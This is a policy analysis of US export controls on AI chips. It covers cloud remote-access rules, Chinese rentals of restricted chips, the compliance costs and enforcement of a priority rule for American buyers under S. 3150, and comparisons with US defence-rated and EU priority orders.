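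Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick). The think tank IAPS supports the legislation, but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that S. 3519 defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. The Senate had not voted by the end of July. Freshfields thought at the time that the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law and might pass as part of the defence bill.

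AIAIAI.FYI lists three chip measures in the House's December defence bill, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. But Chris McGuire described a licence requirement for remote access in that bill, which would be stronger than the Act because the Act leaves the decision to BIS. The requirement's effect on a priority rule would depend on whether it covered data centres inside the United States. If Congress only wrote the November rule into law, the Texas provider could continue as before.

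### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

To apply a limit on foreign use, cloud providers must know which of their customers are foreign. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring every US cloud provider to verify this. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and network addresses, and identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

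The proposal set no minimum rental size, so it would have covered a student in Jakarta who rented one server for an afternoon. It would also have affected Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

The proposal was based on two executive orders, one signed by President Trump in January 2021 and the other by President Biden in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order remained. The department had not completed the rule two years after proposing it, and in February 2026 Tang and Tran wrote that cloud services still lacked a dedicated system of controls.

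Since November, overseas data centres have had to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, to comply with the new licence requirement. The Texas provider has no equivalent general duty.

### Chinese companies that rented restricted chips

News organizations have documented several rentals. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for a Chinese company that had rented about 300 servers there. In November 2025, the Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta so that INF Tech of Shanghai could use them. The Financial Times reported the following month that Tencent was using most of a site in Osaka with about 15,000 Blackwell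 chips. Datasection, a Japanese company, operated the site, and Tencent had arranged the deal through an intermediary.

The table compares these rentals with the November threshold, assuming that each Malaysian server held eight chips as fast as an H200 and that each Blackwell has a TPP of 36,000.

| Renter | Place | Chips | Approximate multiple of the 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
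| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | 2,400 | 3 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,300 | 7 |
| Tencent | Osaka | Most of 15,000 | Up to 45 |

All three would now need a licence unless an exemption applied. Before November, BIS held that renting out computing power did not need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments.

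S. 3150's right of first refusal would not have applied to the sales of the chips rented out in Jakarta and Osaka, because neither Indosat nor Datasection is a buyer from a country of concern. A seller could have supplied both companies without first offering the chips to US buyers, even if it knew that the users would be Chinese.

Smaller rentals can go through resellers. In August 2024, Reuters reported that public tender documents showed at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Amazon then charged roughly $100 an hour for a server with eight H100s, so the money would pay for about 12 days on one server. That amount of computing is far below any threshold meant for large AI models.

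There is less public evidence about rentals inside the United States. According to news reports in 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in American data centres. No public source gives a total for such rentals, and since they need no licence, BIS may not have one either.

Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Investigators have to separate rental from smuggling because, before November, Megaspeed had a much stronger legal defence if the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely than if the servers went to China.

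### What a provider can see

Cloud providers meter their customers' use to bill them, and Tang and Tran point out that providers can cut off access in real time. A chip seller loses that power when it delivers the chip. But a provider's records of its accounts may not show who is behind them.

| What the provider sees | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Which bank or card company vouches for the payer | A subsidiary or reseller can pay for someone else |
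| Account details | The customer's registered name and country | A nominee can open the account |
| Network address | Roughly where the user connects from | A private network can make Shenzhen look like Singapore |
| Number of chips and length of job | Whether the customer could be training a large model | The customer can split the work among several accounts |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one task | Traffic inside one account does not reveal links to another provider |

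A Chinese company can get past all of the first three checks by paying a firm in Singapore to open the account and connecting through that firm's network. The provider could verify the Singapore firm's ownership perfectly and still not find the user. Tang and Tran cite recent reporting that Chinese-linked users had reached cloud providers through such intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions.

Resellers pose the same problem on a larger scale. If a reseller rents 2,000 chips from the Texas provider and divides them among 300 customers, the provider sees one large account. The reseller knows its customers' names, but it has no reason to share them with a supplier that might try to win their business. A contract could require the reseller to give the names to an independent auditor instead.

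The size of a computing job is harder to disguise than the customer's name. Training a large model normally keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips have to exchange data quickly. If a new company with no website suddenly wants 2,000 chips, the cloud provider should call it, whatever its documents show.

### Checking large users or everyone

Limiting duties to large users would leave most customers alone and let providers examine the rest properly. The main weakness of this approach is that customers could stay under the threshold by splitting up their work. Several members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo thought the threshold might need to be ten times lower if a customer could divide a sensitive job among about ten clusters. That would lower the November rule's threshold to 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H200s. Ten ordinary eight-chip servers would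 exceed that, so the duties would cover many university laboratories and start-ups.

Chips in separate clusters exchange data more slowly, which makes splitting impractical for some jobs. The November rule also adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system. This helps more when one operator owns all the sites than when a customer rents from ten competing companies, none of which can see the customer's accounts with the other nine.

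To find such customers, providers would have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of work across accounts. Tang and Tran warn that this would mostly expose lawful users, including researchers and small companies, to more logging and identity checks. They call for limits on what providers collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. This is a serious objection to monitoring everyone, even if providers never look at the content of a job.

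The other main objection is that American providers could lose business. If they ask more questions than their rivals, foreign customers may move to providers elsewhere, or those customers' governments may build their own computing capacity. As with lost chip sales, the harm depends on supply. In a shortage, the provider can probably rent the same chips to an American customer.

A priority rule requires less information than a ban on Chinese access. A provider enforcing a ban has to identify each forbidden user, and missing one large user could defeat the purpose. BIS needs only the share of hours that US users received to measure how much priority helped Americans. If the Texas provider misjudges small accounts that use 2 percent of its hours, its figure for the US share is off by at most two percentage points.

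Congress could therefore limit the reporting duty to providers that claim chips under a right of first refusal. Each provider would report the share of its fleet's chip-hours used by customers from each country, counting each customer under the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. It would document the ownership of its largest customers and accept ordinary billing details for the rest. BIS would receive totals rather than customer names, and an auditor could check a sample of accounts.

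The provider should count a reseller's hours as foreign until the reseller shows otherwise. If 45 percent of the Texas provider's hours go directly to US customers and another 15 percent go to a reseller, the provider could report only 45 percent as US use. The provider would then have a reason to press the reseller for evidence, or to choose a reseller that would supply it.

Congress would still have to set a consequence for a low US share, such as denying further priority to a provider whose share fell below 70 percent. The Texas provider, at 60 percent, would then have to take on more American customers or wait for its next chips without priority. A strict minimum would also penalize American cloud companies for serving customers in allied countries. Limiting only the hours that go to countries of concern would avoid that, but American start-ups could still lose the chips to customers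 in London or Tokyo.

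## What compliance costs chip sellers and their customers

A priority rule already creates work for sellers, server makers and buyers, and reporting who uses rented chips would add to it. Filling in the forms costs the least. Sellers spend more on collecting information, including some that other companies hold, and they could lose far more if a sale falls through or a certificate turns out to be false.

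### The work behind one sale

Suppose Congress has enacted S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, with the January 2026 rule also in effect, and a chip designer agrees to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen. The designer publishes a notice, answers questions from American companies and decides which requests are genuine. Its staff then go through the order book to establish, for each late American order, the promised delivery date, the reason for the delay, and whether the chips share a production line with the H200. Before anyone signs the 12-month forecast, the lawyers compare it with what the company has told investors.

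The designer must also tell BIS how many H200s it has shipped for US use and explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. It may have to ask server makers and distributors where the machines went. The list of remote users has to come from the Chinese recipient or another party that knows them (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*). Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) warn in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* that some of the required information may be difficult to obtain, and point out that BIS never specified what "supporting data" would prove that US supply is sufficient.

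| Party | What it knows | What it has to do | What happens if the information is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, as applicant | Orders, prices and production plans | Publish the notice and sign the certificates | BIS can penalize it |
| Server makers and distributors | Who received the machines | Answer the designer's questions, if their contracts require it | BIS can penalize a company that passes false figures through the designer |
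| Shenzhen cloud company | Its users and its security | Describe its checks and list remote users | BIS can cut off its supply, but US prosecutors would struggle to reach it |
| Testing laboratory | The chips' measured performance | Test a sample from every shipment | BIS can revoke its qualification |
| American buyer | Its owners, money and electricity supply | Request chips and take material steps to buy them | It may lose the chips; BIS would set other penalties |

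The designer bears most of the legal risk because it signs the application. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS generally does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. S. 3150 does not specify whether a seller may rely on what a customer or distributor told it.

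A laboratory's failure can also hurt sellers. If BIS revokes a laboratory's qualification, every exporter using it loses case-by-case review until the exporter finds another laboratory.

### BIS's estimate

BIS expected the January rule to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of work in total. But the same rule lists 29.7 minutes per application, so 100 applications would take 49.5 hours.

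According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Simple Network Application Process and Multipurpose Application Form* (2024), the 29.7 minutes is an average over 78,360 filings of several kinds. BIS allows 17 minutes for an application without supporting documents, and 100 of those would take 28.3 hours. BIS therefore seems to have used the 17-minute figure, although the January rule requires supporting data. It allows 49 minutes for an application with significant documents.

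A better comparison may be showing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that an export control is pointless because foreign suppliers already sell enough of a comparable product, which is also a claim about market supply. BIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 255 hours for each submission. The table applies each estimate to 100 applications, at the $38 an hour BIS assumes for the applicant's staff.

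| Time per application | Total for 100 applications | Cost at $38 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes, without supporting documents | 28.3 hours | $1,077 |
| 29.7 minutes, the average | 49.5 hours | $1,881 |
| 49 minutes, with significant documents | 81.7 hours | $3,103 |
| 255 hours, as for a claim about foreign supply | 25,500 hours | $969,000 |

The last row is probably too high, because a seller could reuse most of its evidence. If ten sellers each spent 255 hours on a first file, and each of the 100 applications then took ten hours of updates, the total would be 3,550 hours. That is still about 125 times BIS's estimate, and $38 an hour is too little to hire an export lawyer.

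The Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires these estimates, counts time spent gathering information as well as submitting it. Seventeen minutes is not enough to reconcile a large order book. But nobody responded when BIS asked for comments on the application form's burden in December 2023. Companies may not have bothered to dispute the figure, since it doesn't affect what they have to file.

### Costs measured elsewhere

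The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows how far off such estimates can be. It required managers of listed companies to certify that their financial controls worked. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year. Two years later, 217 companies told Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The figures are not fully comparable, because the commission left out the outside auditor's fee and the surveyed companies were large. But much of the gap came from documenting and testing controls before managers could certify them, and chip sellers would have to do similar work.

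Proving ownership can be cheap for a simple company. When FinCEN planned its register of beneficial owners, it estimated that the first report would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and $2,615 for one with a complex structure. These estimates assumed that the company could identify its owners. A signed statement from a buyer would cost even less. BIS estimates that it takes between 30 minutes and two hours to prepare the letter in which a foreign recipient of controlled technology promises not to pass it on.

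Checking a foreign customer costs more because the seller depends on the customer to cooperate. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS based its Affiliates Rule, now suspended, on the Treasury's 50 percent test partly to limit the extra burden on business. Many exporters already ran that test for sanctions. They could reuse less of that work for a new 10 percent test for chip buyers, because their existing searches stop at a higher threshold.

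### Why small buyers may miss out

The September 2025 US Senate amendment named small businesses, start-ups and universities among the buyers it was meant to help. S. 3150 mentions none of them and gives start-ups the same deadlines as Microsoft.

The Boston start-up that requests 400 of the chips offered to Shenzhen would pay $12 million, at $30,000 each. The chips fill 50 servers, which need about 500 kilowatts, plus more for cooling. The start-up has to raise the money and find space in a data centre within a few weeks, while a large cloud company may already have a credit line and unused space. A state university may have to invite competing bids before it can spend that much, and the bidding alone could take longer than the 15 business days that S. 3150 allows for material steps.

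The paperwork also costs a small buyer more for each chip. Suppose that finding the notice, reviewing the contract and proving eligibility cost any buyer $20,000:

| Buyer | Chips requested | Compliance cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Texas data-centre operator | 3,000 | $7 |
| Boston start-up | 400 | $50 |
| University laboratory | 16 | $1,250 |

The laboratory's cost is about 4 percent of the chip's price. Audit fees have also been proportionally higher for smaller companies. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

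Small buyers also lost the most when S. 3150 dropped the portal and the system for combining requests that were in the September amendment. A seller free to choose among American buyers could prefer one order for 3,000 chips to dozens of small orders that each need a contract and technical support.

Small exporters get little relief. BIS requires the same application from a distributor with five employees as from Nvidia, though it offers seminars, counselling and a website to help. BIS did not analyse the January rule's effect on small businesses, and the law did not require it to, because BIS could issue the rule without first asking for public comment.

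### What sellers stand to lose

The sellers' strongest objections concern the sale itself. The table gives rough costs for the Shenzhen order, which is worth $300 million at $30,000 a chip.

| Possible cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | 255 hours at $500 an hour | $128,000 |
| A six-week delay | Interest at 8 percent a year | $2.8 million |
| Import tariff | 25 percent of the chips' value | $75 million |
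| Losing the sale | A gross margin of 70 percent, and no other buyer | $210 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | Twice the value of the transaction | $600 million |

The tariff does not pay for any checking, and the seller and the Chinese buyer would have to decide who bears it.

A six-week delay matters most for chips that are already in a warehouse. Neuffer, the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, noted in his letter to Congress that sellers make many chips to order and production takes a long time. A seller could therefore publish its notice when the foreign customer places the order, and complete the process while the foundry makes the chips. The delay would then matter little unless BIS took longer than the foundry did.

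Neuffer also argued that sellers need foreign revenue to pay for research and new equipment, and that US demand for some of the covered chips is limited. The $210 million loss is more realistic for those chips than for the H200, which an American customer would probably buy in a shortage.

He also raised an antitrust concern, since competitors that can see each other's prices can more easily keep them high. S. 3150's confidentiality clause removes most of this risk.

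Supporters can reply that sellers already do much of this work. Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips and keeps a list of companies it will not supply. Supermicro had compliance staff who could hold a shipment. Publicly traded companies forecast supply for their investors. A priority rule would make sellers connect these records and vouch for the result.

This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but the complaint about legal risk less well. Some of what a seller must certify, such as what a foundry would otherwise have made for a rival, is not in the seller's own records. A sales manager can allocate chips on a reasonable guess, but certifying that guess could lead to a penalty.

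Some supporters would not count a blocked sale as a cost. Senator Warren said in January that if BIS applied its rule in good faith, it would not approve any H200 sales to China, because American demand far exceeded supply. On that view, a seller that cannot certify is blocked because of the shortage the rule is meant to address.

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, officials would make the certification. FDD Action (2026) supports this because it thinks American firms should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. Having officials certify would reduce the seller's legal risk, but BIS would still need the seller's data. BIS currently budgets 45 minutes of a licensing officer's time for each application, while the US Senate text would require four certifications with supporting analyses for every licence, so much of the cost would move to the government.

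### Cheaper ways to run a priority rule

A yearly supply file would cut the most duplication. A seller that makes 20 applications a year at 255 hours each would spend 5,100 hours. If it spent 255 hours on one full file and five hours updating it for each application, it would spend 355. The file could go out of date quickly in a shortage, so BIS should require an update whenever US deliveries are delayed and a short confirmation before each shipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act forbids BIS to issue a general licence, which would cover many sales at once, but the Senate text doesn't stop BIS from reusing the same evidence for separate licences.

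A register of approved buyers would save work for both sellers and buyers. If 20 sellers each checked the same 500 companies, and each check took two hours, they would spend 20,000 hours in total. BIS could make the same checks once in 1,000 hours, plus time for renewals. But one mistaken approval would let a front company buy from all 20 sellers. BIS would also have to approve new companies quickly, or the register would favour established buyers.

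Congress could let a seller export despite minor delays to US orders, so that 50 late chips for an Arizona hospital group would not block the export of 10,000 to Shenzhen. But if the law ignored every late order below 100 chips, a seller could keep 100 start-ups waiting for 50 chips each and still certify that it had no backlog. The law should instead cap the total number of chips in small late orders at, say, 1 percent of the seller's recent US deliveries. It could also bar the seller from making the same customer wait twice.

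A reserved share would help small buyers more than an exemption from paperwork would. Congress could set aside 5 percent of each offer for orders below 500 chips and give those buyers 45 days to arrange money and space. In the Shenzhen sale, the seller would hold back 500 chips and could proceed with the other 9,500. Universities could combine their requests through a shared computing centre, which would also solve the electricity problem. Congress would have to write the reserve into the law, because S. 3150 bars officials from favouring one American buyer over another.

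A safe harbour would protect a seller from penalties if it made specified checks but still got something wrong. It would address the largest cost in the table at little expense to the government, and honest sellers would have less reason to abandon lawful sales. But a checklist can protect a careless seller. Prosecutors say the group in the Supermicro case produced false leases and found a friendly auditor, and such evidence could satisfy a checklist. The protection should cover only facts that the seller had to get from others, such as a buyer's ownership, and should end once the seller has reason to doubt them. A seller can check its own order book, so it should remain fully liable for what it certifies about late American orders.

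## Who would check, and how defence-rated orders are enforced

Penalties deter a seller only if BIS is likely to notice a false certificate. BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions to police every kind of controlled export. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the unit was "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than it could handle. He was asking for money, but CSIS had reached a similar view of the bureau a year earlier.

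### What BIS has to work with

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The figures for the whole bureau come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*, and the rest from Kessler. The 2027 fiscal year began in October, but a stopgap law holds most federal programmes at 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Even if Congress then approves the full request, BIS will need time to hire and train 370 people. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last assessed its bureau-wide staffing needs in 2016.

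BIS also has a heavy load of ordinary licence applications. It handled about 38,000 in fiscal 2023, taking an average of 38 days each, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands were stuck. Officials under pressure to clear a backlog have little time to question an exporter's supply figures.

Checking every chip would be impossible. The 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. In recent years BIS has made 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering all kinds of goods. In these checks, officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and still has what it bought.

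Checking the supply certificates is a much smaller job, because there are so few of them. At 75,000 chips each, 879,000 chips is about 12 approvals, and BIS expected the January 2026 rule to bring 100 applications a year. Suppose an official needed 255 hours to test each certificate, the time BIS allows a company to prepare a claim about foreign supply. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year:

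100 × 255 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 14 employees

BIS could find 14 people without waiting for Congress, though few of its investigators are likely to know how a foundry plans production. Kessler's request includes 38 engineers and other technical experts for the bureau's licensing side, and some of them could do this work.

Tracking chips after delivery would take far more people, and abroad it would also depend on other governments. BIS needs the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer in China. Even when a government cooperates, investigators may not find enough evidence to bring charges. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises together in 2025 and questioned a former executive, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her.

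### Large fines, mostly for shipments

BIS penalties rose from a total of $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. The bureau's recent settlements include $252 million with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million with Cadence over chip-design software and $36 million with Bosch over electronics and automotive software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

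All three settlements concerned where a product went, which investigators could check by comparing shipping papers or download records with a list of restricted buyers. None of the cases required BIS to show that an American customer would have received a product sooner, and there is no public case in which BIS has penalized a seller for a false claim about US supply.

The cases also took years. Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university ended in 2021, and the company settled in 2025. If a priority case took as long, a win for BIS would come too late to help a start-up that needed its chips in 2027, because newer chips would have replaced them.

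BIS's fines in 2025 totaled only about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026. A fine near the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value would matter to any seller, but BIS would have to be willing to seek one.

### Proving that a certificate was false

BIS can subpoena a seller's documents and question its staff under oath. Its investigators can therefore see the seller's order book, which other outsiders cannot, but deciding what it proves is difficult.

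Suppose a chip designer certifies in April that it foresees no backlog of US orders over the next year, but by August 900 US orders are late. Under S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, the forecast was false only if the designer could reasonably have foreseen the backlog in April. A March email from the foundry cutting the designer's allocation would be strong evidence that it could have, unlike a sales manager's remark that supply "could get tight".

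A criminal case is harder still, because prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. A court might also borrow from securities law. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A designer that believed its forecast but didn't disclose the foundry's email could therefore be found to have made a misleading statement.

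A false statement about the current backlog should be easier to prove, since late orders have dates. But a seller can keep orders from counting as late by quoting longer delivery times from the start, or by persuading a customer to accept a new date and then recording the order as on time. An investigator should ask for the original delivery promises and every later change to them. Under the January rule, BIS would also have to show that the Chinese sale caused the delay.

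An existing rule partly fills the gap in S. 3150, which does not require a new certificate when the chips ship. BIS treats statements in a licence application as continuing in effect, and the exporter must tell BIS if a material fact changes. If American orders started to run late after the designer applied, BIS could argue that the designer had to report the change. The designer might reply that its certificate described the backlog only on the day it applied, and so was still true. If the designer also had to confirm the backlog before each shipment, that would settle the argument.

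### Who would report a violation

Customers are the most obvious source of complaints, but under the January rule they may never hear of the sale. Those that do may fear losing their place in the queue if they complain. BIS could make complaints safer by accepting them in confidence and then asking for the seller's whole order book, so that the seller could not tell who had complained.

Rival sellers have less to fear from complaining. Only Nvidia and AMD designed the chips in the published approvals, and each watches the other's supply closely. If Nvidia bought extra foundry capacity for China while AMD was waiting for wafers, AMD might hear of it from suppliers. AMD would also have a motive to exaggerate, so BIS should treat its complaint as a lead to investigate.

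Employees know the most about violations, because someone has to move the orders around. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The reward would be at least $60 million on a $600 million penalty, the maximum for the $300 million Shenzhen sale. A reward of that size would tempt people to report honest mistakes as fraud, but it would also make falsifying an order book very risky for managers.

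Because there are few sellers, BIS can also punish them by refusing export licences, which is simpler than imposing a fine. A company needs a licence for each sale to China, and BIS can refuse the next one if it doubts the company's last certificate, without proving in court that the certificate was false. For a seller with billions of dollars of Chinese orders, a six-month refusal could cost more than a fine. Refusing licences is therefore probably the best way to enforce a forecast.

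Licence refusal works only if officials want to use it. AFP's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026) described a rare public rebuke of the Commerce Department by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November, amid questions about its handling of export controls. The New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which summarizes that reporting, the Justice Department later took over the case at its own request, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Nothing public shows that the contact changed the investigation. But refusing a licence leaves so much to officials' judgement that buyers need some assurance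 that the seller cannot talk officials out of it.

Nvidia has promised to do more checking itself. The Associated Press reports that the company will hire three compliance and security officers, who will report to Jensen Huang, its reinstated chief executive. They may well catch smugglers, whom Nvidia has reason to avoid, but they are less well placed to challenge a forecast that allows a profitable sale, because they work for Huang, who wants to make the sale.

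### How a defence-rated order works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already runs a different priority system, which applies to chip factories. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require American companies to fill certain orders first. BIS administers the part that covers most industrial goods, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and rewrote the system's rules in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014).

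Suppose the Air Force orders an aircraft's radar from a Massachusetts contractor, and the radar needs 200 AI chips. The Air Force marks the contract "DO-A1", where DO is the priority level and A1 means aircraft. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders. A few of the most urgent military programmes carry a DX rating, which takes precedence over both, according to *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules.

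The order must also include a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that it is a rated order the supplier has to follow. The supplier needs nothing else to recognize a rated order, so it does not have to investigate who owns the contractor or whether the Air Force needs the radar.

A supplier must normally accept a rated order even if its production is already sold. It can refuse a customer that will not meet its usual terms of sale. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The Code of Federal Regulations also sets time limits for accepting or rejecting the order, which can be as short as hours in an emergency.

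The supplier then has to reschedule its work, but only as far as necessary. A commercial cloud company has to wait for its chips only if the supplier cannot deliver both its order and the radar contractor's on time. The law protects the supplier from liability for the delay, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) explains to contractors.

The rating passes down the supply chain. The contractor puts it on its order for servers, and the server maker puts it on its order for chips. In its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology tells its suppliers to pass ratings to the companies they buy from, including on orders for parts that replace inventory used in a rated order.

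When two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date goes first. If both are due on the same day, the supplier fills the one it received first. A customer or supplier that cannot resolve the conflict this way can send BIS a form asking for "special priorities assistance", and officials will try to find another source or decide which order should go first.

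### How often the system is used and enforced

Federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million rated orders between fiscal 2018 and 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*. The Defense Department placed 84 percent of them, because it rates all its procurement contracts. That figure is a rough estimate based on the number of main contracts. The Department of Energy placed about 412,000, nearly all for nuclear weapons work, and the Commerce Department placed 13.

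The system relies mostly on companies obeying the rules on their own. An older version of *15 C.F.R. Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System* called it "largely self-executing". The Commerce Department can audit a company and, if it finds an accidental violation, tell the company what to correct. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department may then treat a failure to correct the problem as wilful. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply.

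The criminal penalty is much smaller than under export law. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for these orders sets a maximum of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. That fine is a third of the price of one H200, at $30,000 a chip. SkyWater's notice mentions a heavier penalty under related laws, of up to $50,000 and three years in prison. In 2024, FEMA asked Congress to raise the $10,000 fine to $100,000 because it hadn't changed since 1950. Prosecutions seem to have been very rare.

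Defence contractors nevertheless have good reason to comply, because they want the next contract and the agency that placed the order knows whether the goods arrived. A US buyer, by contrast, may never hear of a sale to China. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can generally track when they place a rating but cannot see whether a company had to move other orders to meet it. Industry representatives said that ratings sometimes stopped partway down the supply chain because suppliers did not know they had to pass them on.

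The US government used rated orders in a civilian shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 GAO identified 43 contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies had used ratings or paid to expand production of medical supplies. Officials said that nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators and 166.5 million respirators ordered under rated contracts had arrived by September 2020. It is unclear how much the ratings helped, because the government was also spending heavily and manufacturers were increasing output anyway.

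Ratings worked less well further up the supply chain. More than ten companies with rated orders tried to buy the same scarce fabric, used in respirators and ventilators, at the same time. Each had priority over ordinary customers but not over the others, and agencies had to meet to resolve the conflict. A rule that gave every American AI company equal priority would create the same conflict over memory chips or packaging.

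The government also has a blunter power, the allocation order, which controls how companies distribute a material. Agencies used it once between 2018 and 2024, to stop hoarding and exports of protective equipment. As a result, two American companies had to sell their imported masks to the health department. This is the nearest precedent for keeping scarce goods in the United States, and it covered a short list of products in an emergency.

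### The European Union's priority orders

The EU can also give chip orders priority over other orders. Its Chips Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), created this power, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would widen it. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains how the proposed version would work.

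Before acting, the Commission would need "concrete and reliable evidence" of a serious disruption that had caused significant shortages and stopped critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products. Scarcity alone would not be enough. The Commission would then ask the Council, where national governments vote, to declare a crisis by qualified majority. The first declaration could last up to 12 months. The critical sectors include health, energy, defence and digital infrastructure, so a cloud provider might qualify, but an ordinary AI start-up probably would not.

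During a crisis, the Commission could order a company to prioritise a product for a critical sector if the company had a special status under the Act or had accepted this duty in return for public money. The customer would have to show that it could not have avoided the shortage through its own precautions. The Commission would have to hear the supplier before issuing the order and could not demand something technically impossible or ruinous. As in the United States, the supplier would not be liable to the customers it kept waiting.

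A supplier that refused could face a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue:

€10 billion ÷ 365 × 1.5% ≈ €411,000 a day

That is a much stronger deterrent than the American fine. But the EU does not appear to have used the power since 2023, so nobody knows whether companies would comply or how long the procedure would take. The power's reach is also limited, because the EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on Asia and the United States for the most advanced ones.

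### Ranking orders and ranking buyers

| | US defence-rated order | Proposed EU priority order | S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns priority | The order supports an approved programme | A critical sector needs the product in a declared crisis | The buyer is a United States person |
| Who decides | An authorized agency or contractor | The Commission, after the Council declares a crisis | The seller, under BIS rules |
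| What the seller has to recognize | A rating, date, signature and statement | An order from the Commission | A US person making a genuine request |
| Who may have to wait | Any customer with a lower rating or none | Any other customer | A buyer in a country of concern |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day | Export-law penalties of up to twice the sale's value, with details left to BIS |

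The American and European systems rank orders by what the goods are for, and a public body approves that purpose before the supplier has to act. S. 3150 instead ranks buyers by nationality. Any of millions of US persons can ask for priority, and no official reviews the request before it reaches the seller. The seller has to decide whether the buyer is a US person and is serious about buying, and BIS later has to judge whether that decision was right.

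A rated order is also easier to enforce because the seller promises something specific. If the Air Force orders 200 chips for delivery on 1 June, it can check whether they arrived. The seller's certificate under S. 3150 is harder to check because it covers all the seller's American customers, including some that BIS does not know about.

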